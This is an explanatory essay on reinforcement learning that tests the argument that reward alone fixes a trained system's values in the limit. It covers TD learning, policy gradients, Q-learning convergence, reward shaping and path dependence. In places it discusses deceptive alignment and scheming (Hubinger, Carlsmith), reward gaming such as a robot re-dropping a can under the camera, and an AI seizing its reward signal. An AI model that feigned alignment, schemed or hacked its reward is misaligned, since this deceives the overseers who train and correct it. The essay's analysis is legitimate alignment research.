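# The convergence argument: does only the reward signal matter in the limit of training?

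## Reward, credit assignment and learned values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, a number it receives for its actions. Training changes the system so that actions that lead to high reward become more frequent. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and language models this way, and psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how animals learn. The convergence argument is part of the debate about how to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. The claim is that any competent learning algorithm, given enough training on the same reward, ends at the same behaviour, so the details of how it learned make no difference to what it pursues. Most of the vocabulary needed to judge that claim is standard, and the usual reference is Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement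 Learning* (2018).

### The robot and its reward

A robot that tidies an office might receive a reward of 1 each time a camera above the bin registers a piece of rubbish falling in, and 0 at all other times. Sutton and Barto use a similar robot, which earns one point for each empty drink can it collects and loses three whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. They advise designers to reward the result they want and leave the method to the learner. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces but lose the game, and a robot rewarded for picking up cans might pick up the same can repeatedly.

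The robot's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s, usually written π(a|s). With a can in front of its gripper, the robot might have a 90 per cent chance of grasping and a 10 per cent chance of driving past. Nobody has to write this rule down. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning adjusts the strengths of its connections, called weights.

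A single reward says little about how well the robot is doing, because driving to the bin earns nothing until it gets there. What matters is the return, the sum of all the rewards that follow a given moment t, with later ones usually counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here R is the reward at each later step and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a can that drops into the bin on the next step contributes 1 to the return, and one that drops two steps later contributes 0.81. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and a robot that maximised this return would have no reason to cross the room for a can. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the robot never stops working. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

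The value function gives, for each situation, the return to expect from there on under a given policy:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen next. Holding a can next to the bin has a high value even though the robot has not yet earned any reward. The word "value" can be confusing because, in the debate about AI systems, "values" are what a trained system pursues or avoids, whereas a value function only forecasts reward.

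A reward-optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. A task can have several. If the robot can reach a can by going left or right around a desk, and both routes are equally long, then always going left, always going right and tossing a coin are all optimal. Textbook definitions also differ in a way that will matter for values. Sutton and Barto require an optimal policy to do at least as well as every other policy from every possible situation. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, require only the highest expected return from the start of an episode (one run of the task). Suppose the robot always starts in the office and its policy never takes it into the kitchen. Under the second definition, that policy can be optimal whatever it would do in the kitchen.

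Learners seldom reach an optimal policy in either sense. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Sutton and Barto estimate that computing the optimal value function exactly would have taken the fastest computers of their day thousands of years. Practical methods approximate, and spend most of their computation on the situations that come up often.

### Credit assignment

The robot drives through a doorway, turns once on the spot for no reason, picks up a can, carries it to the bin and lets go. It then receives a reward of 1. Some of those actions helped to produce the reward and the turn did not, but the number doesn't show which actions helped. Credit assignment is the part of a learning algorithm that determines which actions, thoughts or connections to strengthen or weaken after a reward. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961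 that a vast number of internal decisions lie behind each success. They describe it as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience, but they don't settle what credit is mathematically. A robot with a neural network needs both kinds of credit assignment that they distinguish: temporal, which concerns the actions in a sequence, and structural, which concerns the individual weights of the network.

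One widespread solution to the temporal problem is temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each situation and corrects it after every step, without waiting for the end of the run. Suppose the robot goes from situation s to situation s' and receives reward r on the way. The prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

The first two terms are a new estimate of the value of s that uses one more step of experience, and the last term is the old estimate. If δ (delta) is positive, things went better than the old estimate implied. The algorithm then moves V(s) a fraction of the way towards the new estimate.

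The table shows the estimates over repeated runs in which the robot sees a can, picks it up, reaches the bin and drops the can in. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction is half of the error.

| Situation | Start | After run 1 | After run 2 | After run 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a can | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Holds the can | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
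| Is at the bin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |

In the first run, the only error occurs at the bin, where the reward is 1 and the estimate is 0. In the second run, the estimate at the bin is already 0.5, so the value of holding a can rises by 0.225 (half of 0.9 × 0.5). By the third run, the error is positive when the robot picks up the can, before any reward arrives, so credit has moved back from the bin to the pick-up. Once the estimates are right, δ is zero at all three steps. If the camera then failed to register a can, δ at the bin would be −1.

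The robot can use these estimates to choose the action that leads to the more valuable situation. It also has to explore, which means trying actions that its current policy does not favour. Otherwise it would never find a second bin behind the door.

### Policy gradient and backpropagation

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy itself and can do without a value function. The robot acts, records what it did and what return followed, and then changes its weights θ (theta) by this rule:

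θ ← θ + α (Gₜ − b) ∇ ln π(aₜ|sₜ)

The last part of the formula, the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken, is the direction to shift the weights to make that action more likely in that situation. The return Gₜ minus a baseline b determines how far to shift them, and whether to do so in that direction or the opposite one. The step size α (alpha) is a small constant. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses variants of this rule, where each fragment of text the model writes counts as an action.

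A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward, or here from the return, before an update, so that the update depends on whether the outcome was better or worse than that number. Suppose the robot is at a fork and goes left or right with equal probability. Going left brings a return of 0.8 and going right 0.6. One weight controls the choice, and raising it favours the left. For a standard (logistic) policy, the gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 after a left turn and −0.5 after a right turn. Without a baseline, the updates before scaling by α are +0.4 after a left turn and −0.3 after a right turn, because any positive return reinforces the choice that led to it. The weight rises by 0.05 on average, but individual updates move it up or down by much more than that. With a baseline of 0.7, the update is +0.05 after either turn, so the average is the same but the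 updates no longer vary. Sutton and Barto show that, in general, a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the action, and that a good one can speed up learning a great deal.

The basic rule strengthens the pointless turn on the spot as well as the pick-up, because a good return followed both. The difference between them shows only over many runs, some with the turn and some without. Actor–critic methods reduce this problem by combining the two approaches. A value function (the critic) supplies the prediction error δ at each step, and δ replaces Gₜ − b in the update of the policy (the actor). An action then gets credit for the change in expected return that immediately follows it.

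The remaining problem is structural, because a network may have billions of weights and the update depends on how a small change in each would alter the probability of the action. Backpropagation computes these effects in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the network layer by layer and records the activity of every unit. The backward pass works back from the output, using the chain rule to obtain a derivative for each weight, which the update uses to correct that weight. Because the network uses the same weights in many situations, an update that makes the robot more likely to grasp a can in the office also changes, to some degree, what it would do with a bottle in the kitchen.

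Brains appear to handle the structural problem differently. When a monkey receives an unexpected drop of juice, neurons that release the chemical dopamine fire in a burst. After the monkey has learned that a cue announces the juice, the burst comes at the cue, and if the juice then fails to arrive, firing drops below its usual rate. The prediction error δ behaves much like this. In Sutton and Barto's account, dopamine broadcasts a common error signal to a great many synapses (the junctions between neurons), and each synapse changes according to that signal and the recent activity of the two neurons it joins. *Frozen algorithms*, an article on how the brain's wiring helps learning, likens a single number of this kind to a tennis coach's mark out of ten for a whole serve, which leaves the player to work out what to change. A broadcast reward can in principle train a many-layered network, as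 the computer scientist Ronald Williams proved in 1992, but in practice backpropagation is considerably faster. How brains manage is unknown, and according to *Local processors*, an article on computation in the branches of neurons, it remains unclear how purely local rules could match backpropagation in deep networks. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank the dopamine hypothesis among the most influential ideas in neuroscience but add that it is "not without controversy". Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, describe dopamine signals that track errors in predicting actions and carry no information about reward value. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface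 task*, trained mice to test whether the cortex also has teaching signals specific to single neurons.

### Behaviour in training and values

Suppose that after a month of training the robot puts every piece of rubbish in the office into the bin by the shortest route. That describes its behaviour in training, whereas its values (or motivations) are what it pursues or avoids, including in situations that never arose in training. The robot might pursue a clean floor, rubbish in the bin, or a high count from the camera, and in the training office all of these call for the same actions. If a cleaner takes the bin away and leaves an open sack, a robot that pursues a clean floor can use the sack, while one that pursues rubbish in the bin goes looking for the bin. A robot that pursues the count might repeatedly take one can out from under the camera and drop it in again, if it discovered that this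 works. A clean floor is a proxy for reward, meaning something that goes along with reward in training and that a system can pursue in its place.

High reward is therefore weak evidence about what a policy does outside the situations where it earned that reward. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, learned by temporal differences and played with exceptional skill. Sutton and Barto note that it may still choose badly in a large fraction of possible positions, those that never come up against expert opponents. Poor choices there barely reduce its reward. That example concerns competence, but a system can also be competent in an unfamiliar situation while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend.

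Where a system's values are stored depends on its design. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on hypothetical brain-like AI systems, assumes that one learning process updates beliefs about the world and another, a form of temporal-difference learning, updates desires based on reward. If somebody tells a robot built this way that the bin is now in the corridor, it will drive there with its desires unchanged. If it starts to earn reward for bottles, it acquires a new desire. In that design, the learned value function comes close to being the system's values in the ordinary sense. A network that learns by policy gradient alone has no such built-in division. The same weights hold what it has learned about offices and whatever it pursues there, so an observer has to infer what it pursues from what the robot does.

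A learning process converges when it approaches a state that further training no longer changes, as when the estimates in the table settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Training is path dependent when the trained system depends on the order and details of its training as well as on its reward and data. For example, two robots that practised on the same cans and paper for the same rewards would show path dependence if they later treated the sack differently because one had started with the cans and the other with the paper.

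## The convergence argument, premise by premise

According to the convergence argument, if the two robots that treat the open sack differently both kept learning for long enough, the difference would disappear. The same would be true of two robots with different learning algorithms, such as temporal-difference learning and the basic policy gradient rule. After a week, the policy gradient robot might still make the pointless turn on the spot before it picks up a can. But the turn delays the reward by a step, which, with γ at 0.9, lowers the return from the moment the robot sees the can from 0.81 to 0.729. An algorithm that can detect this difference in return will eventually remove the turn and, according to the argument, every other trace of how the robot learned.

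### The four premises

In its strongest form, the argument concerns learners with the same reward and the same environment, and it has four premises:

1. A competent learning algorithm keeps improving expected reward while improvement is possible.
2. Training lasts long enough for the algorithm to reach the optimum.
3. All algorithms that reach the optimum reach the same policy.
4. Systems with the same policy have the same values.

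It follows that credit assignment affects how fast a system acquires its final values but not what those values are. The order of the training tasks and the network's initial weights don't affect the final values either. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 is close to a definition of competence. If there is a second bin just behind the door, an algorithm that forever sends the robot to the far end of the office has missed an improvement. But "possible" is ambiguous. Some algorithms make only small changes to a policy and stop when no small change helps, even if a very different policy would earn more. The argument needs algorithms that also find such policies, which here requires exploring behind the door.

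Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, even for an algorithm that never stops improving. Suppose the robot's expected return starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 in the first month, 0.05 in the second, 0.025 in the third and so on. The return rises every month but never gets past 0.7, although the best policy earns 0.81. To rule this out, a defender of the argument can appeal to a convergence theorem, a proof that a particular algorithm approaches an optimal policy under stated conditions.

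Developers may also end training early on purpose, for example when a second measurement of the system looks best. One reply is that this only changes the reward, because the developers are now selecting for the original reward plus the second measurement. But selection by the second measurement is much weaker. Training uses the reward to adjust the weights at every update, while a developer who uses the second measurement to pick the best of twelve finished runs adds at most about 3.6 bits of information (log₂ 12).

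How hard premises 3 and 4 are to defend depends on what counts as the same policy. In the full sense, a policy covers every possible situation, including an office with a sack instead of a bin. Two robots with the same policy in this sense would do the same thing with the sack, and it is hard to see how their values could differ, so premise 4 is nearly true by definition. But premise 3 is then very hard to satisfy, because training has to determine what the robots do in situations where they never received a reward. In the narrow sense, a policy covers only behaviour in the training office. This makes premise 3 easier to satisfy, apart from ties such as the two equally long routes around the desk, but premise 4 then requires behaviour in one office to determine values everywhere. An argument that uses the narrow sense in premise 3 and the full sense in premise 4 fails, even if each premise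 looks plausible on its own.

### The weaker claim

A weaker claim is that more training moves every learner closer to the reward function but never all the way. Steven Byrnes makes this claim about brain-like AI systems in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He argues that the two learning processes in his design, one for beliefs and one for desires, tend to make the system's desires "an ever-closer match to the reward function", including its mistakes. Suppose the camera above the bin counts a sheet of paper twice if it flutters on the way down. A robot that likes a clean floor will get slightly more reward when it happens to drop paper from a height. Each extra reward strengthens the habit and, in Byrnes's design, a desire for fluttering paper.

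This claim doesn't need premises 2 and 3. It needs premise 1, at least as a tendency, and some link between behaviour and values in place of premise 4. An update that raises reward has to bring what the robot pursues closer to the reward, not just make the robot better at cleaning floors. Byrnes's design provides this link because the reward acts directly on desires. For a network that learns by policy gradient alone, the link needs a separate argument.

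The push towards the reward also depends on how often the learner meets cases in which its present aim earns less than pursuing reward would. The robot might meet fluttering paper every day. But if the reward stops matching the cleanliness of the floor only when the robot seizes the camera, and it never tries that, training gives it no push towards the reward. Systems that learn from human ratings are probably closer to the first case, because they can nearly always gain something by guessing what the rater will like.

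The weaker claim doesn't show that credit assignment affects only speed. Suppose we could measure how far a robot's values are from the reward function. If two robots are each within a distance d of it, they are at most 2d apart, so if d shrinks to zero, their differences vanish. But d can keep shrinking but level off above zero, just as the return in the earlier example keeps rising but never passes 0.7, in which case the robots could stay different permanently. Even if d goes to zero, the robots can differ at every point before the limit, and any robot that people use will be at one of those points.

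### Who accepts which premises

Byrnes makes the strong claim about the limit itself, writing that endlessly updating desires leads to "reward function maximization". He adapts the opening of *Anna Karenina* to say that "all reward-maximizers are alike". He finds some comfort in this, because people can examine a reward function in advance and ask which strategies it would rate highly. They would not foresee all of them, just as they can't predict the next move of the chess program Stockfish. If the updates stop early, the system's desires may depend on which ones it formed first, and perhaps even on the random numbers used to start the training run.

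Byrnes, however, thinks that an agent's goals depend on its training environment as well as its reward function. He agreed with this point when a reader compared aligning an AI system to bringing up a child, but added that no environment could make up for a bad reward function. He takes a similar view of animals. A mouse that has learned to expect cheese after a certain smell will generally unlearn this if the smell stops predicting cheese. On his account, the mouse's behaviour therefore depends mostly on its innate rewards and where it ends up living, and hardly at all on how it grew up.

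In *Heritability, behaviorism, and within-lifetime RL*, Byrnes extends this picture to people and contrasts it with one in which they learn early and then get stuck. He prefers continuous learning for empirical reasons. Parenting style can affect how children behave, but the effects fade when the children grow up. Whole populations also change, as Americans did when most of them dropped their opposition to gay marriage. These observations count against a permanent imprint from childhood, but they are much weaker evidence for premise 2, because people can keep learning all their lives without coming near an optimum.

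The AI researcher Alex Turner rejects the appeal to convergence theorems. He mainly disputes premise 2. The theorems assume a learner that keeps trying everything, and real agents do not do that. If they did, he argues, our own learning would force us into drug addiction. He also disputes premise 4 in its narrow sense, arguing that selecting a system for high reward selects it just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward.

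In an online discussion of value in humans, animals and AI, one participant argued that if the theorems did not hold reasonably well in practice, nobody would use reinforcement learning, because agents would end up far from where their designers had put the reward. This is reasonable support for premise 1 and the weaker claim, but it does little to support premise 4. Another participant replied that reaching the right place shows only that an agent reliably gets there, and that the agent may or may not care about reward. The first participant also agreed with Turner that simple reward maximisation is a poor model of people.

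Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger consider a kind of convergence with a different basis. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, they describe a world of low path dependence, in which the final result of training is "overdetermined" and early interventions do little to change it. They are mostly agnostic about whether we live in that world. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger leans slightly towards thinking we do, partly because some networks do poorly at an arithmetic task for a very long time and then learn exactly the right algorithm.

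When path dependence is low, similar training processes end at essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on. Which solution they reach depends partly on the inductive bias of the process, its tendency to find one solution when others would score equally well. Hubinger gives the example of a network that learns to tell blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. The network could use either colour or form to get a perfect score in training, but tests with the colours swapped show that networks consistently use colour. Since form would have scored just as well, the score can't explain why they converge on colour. A learning algorithm with a different bias might always converge on form. So even when path dependence is low, the learning algorithm can have a permanent effect, which the convergence argument rules out.

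Hubinger also rejects premise 4 in its narrow sense. He worries about models that understand what their developers want and do it in training just to avoid being changed. During training, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares the developers' aims.

Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems will feign good behaviour in training in order to gain power later. If stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in many small steps, favours one kind of model over another and can always find a way to the kind it favours, then enough training leads there and the path "won't really matter". For example, training might first produce a system with long-term aims that involve power, then turn it into one that seeks only the reward of the current episode, because the second system needs less reasoning. The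 reverse might happen if simple goals count for more than speed and the first system's goals are simpler. In both cases the end point depends on how the method trades off simplicity against speed, not on the path. Carlsmith sets both cases aside in the analysis that follows, where he assumes that the order of learning can have a lasting influence.

### What depends on the answer

The argument bears on whether a learner unlike the brain could acquire humanlike values. Human drives make pain bad, food good when we are hungry, and some kinds of contact with other people rewarding. Suppose engineers wrote these drives into a reward function and used it to train an ordinary neural network by policy gradient and backpropagation. If the four premises hold, the network would end up with the values that any competent learner acquires from those drives in that environment, even though brains assign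 credit differently. If the premises fail, the engineers might also have to copy the brain's learning rule, and perhaps the order of experiences in a human childhood.

Even if the premises hold, the network would acquire human values only if people also reach the optimum, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. Byrnes writes that he has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. Other people turn down experiences for the same reason, including ones they expect to enjoy. A network that reached the optimum for human drives would pursue whatever those drives reward most, which could include things that people take care to avoid, so full convergence might take the network away from human values. To prevent this, engineers would have to reproduce how human learning stops short of the optimum.

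If the strong claim is true, alignment researchers should put their effort into the reward. Early training in honesty would not last unless the reward kept supporting it, and checking the system's goals halfway through training would reveal little about the finished system. Two companies that used the same reward in the same environment would get systems with the same values, however much their methods differed.

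High path dependence would make it more useful to intervene during training. As Hebbar and Hubinger point out, a small amount of well-chosen training early on could have a large effect. Developers could also examine a system while it is still simple enough to understand, and what they found would have a good chance of remaining true of the final version. But small differences in procedure could lead to systems with different aims, so a company might have to copy another's training exactly to repeat its success.

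If only the weaker claim is true, mistakes in the reward do more damage the longer training continues, so designers have reason both to correct the reward and to think about which updates to allow. Byrnes considers the reward especially important because he expects advanced AI systems to keep learning after their release, when designers can't control what the systems learn from.

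## What the convergence theorems require

Defenders of premise 2, the claim that training lasts long enough to reach the optimum, can cite convergence theorems for several reinforcement learning algorithms. The proofs are undisputed, but people disagree about whether real training meets the theorems' conditions and, when it does, how long training takes to approach the optimum.

### Value iteration

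The simplest result concerns value iteration, a way of calculating optimal values for somebody who already knows all the rules of the environment. Suppose the office robot stands near the left end of a corridor. One step left takes it through an exit, which ends the episode with a reward of 1. Eleven steps right take it through another exit, which ends the episode with a reward of 10. There are no other rewards, and γ is 0.9. Value iteration starts with any table of estimates, say 0 for every position, and repeatedly sweeps through the table, replacing each estimate with the best value that one step of lookahead can find:

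V(s) ← maxₐ [r + γV(s')]

After the first sweep, the position next to the far exit has a value of 10. After the second, its neighbour has a value of 9, and after the third, the next position has a value of 8.1. The near exit gives the robot's starting position a value of 1 for the first ten sweeps. On the eleventh, the far reward raises that value to 10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5. Going left is worth 1, so the optimal policy is to go right.

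The initial estimates make no difference because each sweep is a contraction, meaning it brings any two tables closer together. Suppose two tables differ by at most 100 in any position. The rewards are the same for both, and the lookahead multiplies everything else by 0.9, so the new values of each action differ by at most 90. Picking the best action can't widen the gap. After two sweeps the tables differ by at most 81, and after 44 sweeps by less than 1. The table of true optimal values is the only one that a sweep leaves unchanged, and every other table approaches it at this rate.

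This is the convergence argument in its purest form, since the course of the calculation doesn't affect the result. But value iteration never has to explore, because it updates every position on every sweep, including those next to the far exit, and whoever runs it supplies the rewards and the effects of every action in advance.

### The Q-learning theorem

Q-learning does without that knowledge. For each action in each situation it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. When the robot takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and arrives in s', the algorithm moves the estimate part of the way towards a new one:

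Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s', b)]

Christopher Watkins outlined a convergence proof in his 1989 thesis, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave it in full. With probability 1, the estimates converge to the true optimal values, provided that the rewards are bounded and training meets four conditions:

- The learner has a separate table entry for every action in every situation, and the table is finite.
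- It tries every action in every situation infinitely often.
- The step sizes α shrink, but not too fast. For each entry they must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.
- The environment stays fixed, so that the average reward and the chances of each next situation depend only on the current situation and action.

A step size α that shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is suitable. If α stays at 0.1 and outcomes are partly random, the estimates keep fluctuating with recent outcomes. If α shrinks as fast as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the initial estimate keeps a weight of 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which tends to one half. The learner therefore remains path dependent however long it trains.

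Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card in the deck records one experience, with the newest on top, except the bottom card, which holds the initial estimates. To take an action, you search down the deck for cards that record the same action in the same situation, and accept each match with probability α. Once you accept a card, you collect its reward, move to the next situation it records, and continue with only the cards below it. If you reach the bottom card, you receive the initial estimate and the game ends. The learner's current Q-values are exactly the optimal values of this game. As the deck grows, the game becomes more like the real environment, and the chance of reaching the bottom card within any fixed number of moves falls to zero.

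Watkins and Dayan accept that trying every action in every state infinitely often may seem a strong condition, but point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. An action the robot has stopped trying might be the best one. Later proofs used other methods and gave more precise rates of convergence, according to the short history in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021).

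Q-learning has relatively few requirements for how the robot explores, because its update uses the best next action even if the robot takes a different one. On-policy algorithms learn only about the policy they are currently following. Singh and colleagues explain that a convergence proof for these algorithms has to specify the exploration in more detail, because what the learner updates depends on what it does. Most reinforcement learning on language models is closer to on-policy learning than to Q-learning.

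### How long the corridor takes

Suppose the robot uses Q-learning in the corridor, and its early successes at the near exit have led it to prefer left in every position. Random exploration makes it step right 5 per cent of the time. Each episode has some chance of reaching every position, so in an endless run the robot tries both steps in every position infinitely often. With suitable step sizes, the theorem applies and the robot will eventually learn to go right.

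To find out how long this takes, number the positions from 0 at the near exit to 12 at the far exit, with the robot starting at 1. Let h(k) be the probability of reaching the far exit first from position k. Since the robot moves right with probability 0.05 and left with probability 0.95,

h(k) = 0.05 h(k + 1) + 0.95 h(k − 1)

It follows that each increase in h from one position to the next is 19 times the previous one. The increases have to add up to 1 over the whole corridor, so

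h(1) = 1 / (1 + 19 + 19² + … + 19¹¹) = 18 / (19¹² − 1) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁵

The robot reaches the far exit in about one episode in 10¹⁴. At a thousand episodes a second, the first success would take about 3,900 years on average. That success would change the robot's preference only at the last position before the exit. Credit moves back one position at a time, so the robot would have to reach that position again by chance before its preference could change one position earlier.

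The result is extremely sensitive to how the robot behaves before it has found the reward:

| Share of steps to the right | Chance of reaching the far exit in one episode |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 12 |
| 25% | 1 in about 270,000 |
| 10% | 1 in about 35 billion |
| 5% | 1 in about 120 trillion |

A robot that began by wandering at random would probably find the far exit within a couple of dozen episodes. It could then learn to go right while the other robot was still going left, although both have the same reward, environment and learning rule. The theorem is true of both robots, but no real run of the robot that goes left would get near the limit. A defender might answer that an algorithm that explores so badly isn't competent. That moves the problem to premise 1, which would then require an algorithm that explores well in any environment it might meet.

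### Reward shaping

Designers can shorten the wait with reward shaping, which adds extra rewards for progress. Careless shaping changes what the learner ends up doing. Toryn Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

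Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each situation a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s':

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The robot earns a bonus when it rides towards the goal and loses the same amount, after discounting, when it rides away. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, and if the end of the episode has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That term depends only on where the robot started, so the robot can't affect it. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the optimal policies stay the same.

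In the corridor, a designer could set the potential of each position to its optimal value, 3.5 at the start and 10 next to the far exit. Every step to the right then earns 0, including the last one, where the shaping term of −10 cancels the reward. Leaving by the near exit earns 1 − 3.5 = −2.5. Going right is still better than going left by 2.5, but the robot no longer needs to reach the far exit to learn this. If all its estimates start at 0, it needs to try going left at most once in each position before it prefers going right. Setting this potential requires the designer to know the optimal values already, but rough guesses help too. Ng and colleagues used estimates of distance to a goal, or of progress through a series of subgoals, and substantially reduced learning time.

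Potential-based shaping is the clearest case for the convergence argument. Credit reaches the early steps by a different route and learning is faster by many orders of magnitude, but the optimal policies provably don't change. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping the rewards with a potential has the same effect on Q-learning as adding that potential to the initial estimates. Given the same experiences, the two learners make identical updates, and under the usual ways of choosing actions they behave identically. Wiewiora also points out that a learner may take exponentially long to reach a goal for the first time if its initial estimates are too low, whereas with optimistic estimates, in an environment without randomness, the time grows only polynomially with the number of situations and actions.

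Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other transformation of this kind preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Even so, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023). Shaping is also evidence against the idea that a trained system's values match its reward. Two designers can use reward signals that differ at every step and have the same optimal policies, so you can't tell from an optimal robot's behaviour which signal trained it. Alex Turner cites shaping in a footnote to his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) as a counterexample to the view that rewards represent ultimate preferences.

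### What neural networks lose

A black-and-white camera image of 100 by 100 pixels can take about 10³⁰¹⁰ forms, so a robot that sees through a camera can't keep a table entry for each one. It needs a network that applies what it learns from one image to others. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table.

Sutton and Barto's textbook gives a small example of how this can happen. A learner has a single weight w, and its estimates for two situations are w and 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct value of w is 0. The learner updates only on moves from the first situation to the second. With γ at 0.9, the prediction error is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w. With a step size of 0.1, each update increases w by 8 per cent. If w starts at 1, it passes 2,000 within a hundred updates. If a table stored the two estimates separately, the first would move towards 0.9 times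 the second and stay there. Here the same weight controls both, so each correction pushes the target further away. Sutton and Barto attribute the danger to combining shared weights, updates based on other estimates, and experience that doesn't match the policy being learned. Many systems that combine all three work well in practice, but there is no general guarantee that they will.

Policy gradient methods without a critic avoid this feedback loop because they learn from the returns the robot actually receives. But they are very slow to correct a policy that has become confident in the wrong action. In the usual softmax form, the policy turns a score for each action into a probability, and the average update to a score is proportional to the action's probability. At the fork, left brings the robot 0.8 and right brings 0.6. If the robot goes left half the time, the average update in favour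 of left is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If it goes left only once in a thousand times, the update is 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.2, about 250 times smaller. Some simple learners even settle permanently on the wrong action.

With a table and exact gradients, softmax policy gradient does converge to an optimal policy in the limit. But Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed environments in which the number of updates needed is at least

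(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

where |S| is the number of situations, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the learner has to look. That is the time needed just to bring the average shortfall in value down to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1. Poor exploration isn't to blame. The learner starts with equal probabilities for at most three actions, starts its episodes evenly across all situations, and knows the exact gradient at every update.

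The delay comes from credit assignment along a chain of situations. If one main situation in the chain takes time T, the one two places later takes at least about T^1.5. Ignoring constants, if the first two need 1,000 updates each, the third needs about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion.

This is a worst case, and it depends on the update rule. Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the updates, reaches a near-optimal policy in a number of steps that doesn't grow with the number of situations. Li and colleagues note that this variant underlies widely used algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation). But its bound also assumes a table and exact gradients. If changing the update rule can determine whether a training run is feasible, then credit assignment decides which policy a real system ends up with, even where the limit is the same.

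### Agents that can't try everything

Turner argues that people would become drug addicts if the theorems applied to them, using an example much like the corridor. The drug is extremely rewarding but available only on the other side of the world, and value iteration would carry its high value back from place to place until the learner set off to get it. He also argues that an AI system that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. Designers wouldn't build a system that explored like that, so the systems they do build need not discover what happens when they seize control of their own reward.

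Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a formal version of the point about self-destruction. They consider an agent that is certain to approach optimal performance in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying every course of action. If it stopped trying one, it would never become optimal in an environment that matches everything it has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. If the true environment has no such permanent reward and there is always some way for the agent to destroy itself, it will eventually do so unless it first loses the ability to, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation. The agent still satisfies the definition of optimality afterwards, because the definition requires only that it do as well as possible from its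 current situation, and by then it can't do any better.

They also give an example of a sensible agent that stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or never gives anything. The agent starts out 50 per cent sure that the second action will never give a reward. After trying it at step 100 and receiving nothing, the agent is about 99 per cent sure, and with γ at 0.9 another try is worth less than 0.46 in expectation, compared with 0.5 for the first action. So the agent never tries again, even if the rewards would start at step 101. This shows that one of premises 1 and 2 can hold without the other. The agent makes the best possible use of its beliefs at every step, but may never find the optimal policy, and the policy it settles on depends on its initial beliefs and early experience.

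These results apply only to agents that cannot be restarted. Watkins and Dayan's theorem allows each experience to start in any state, and engineers can restart a simulated robot after a crash or restore a test environment after a language model deletes its files. Restarts let an agent recover from its mistakes, but they don't ensure that it tries every possible action. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token replies, so no model will try them all even once.

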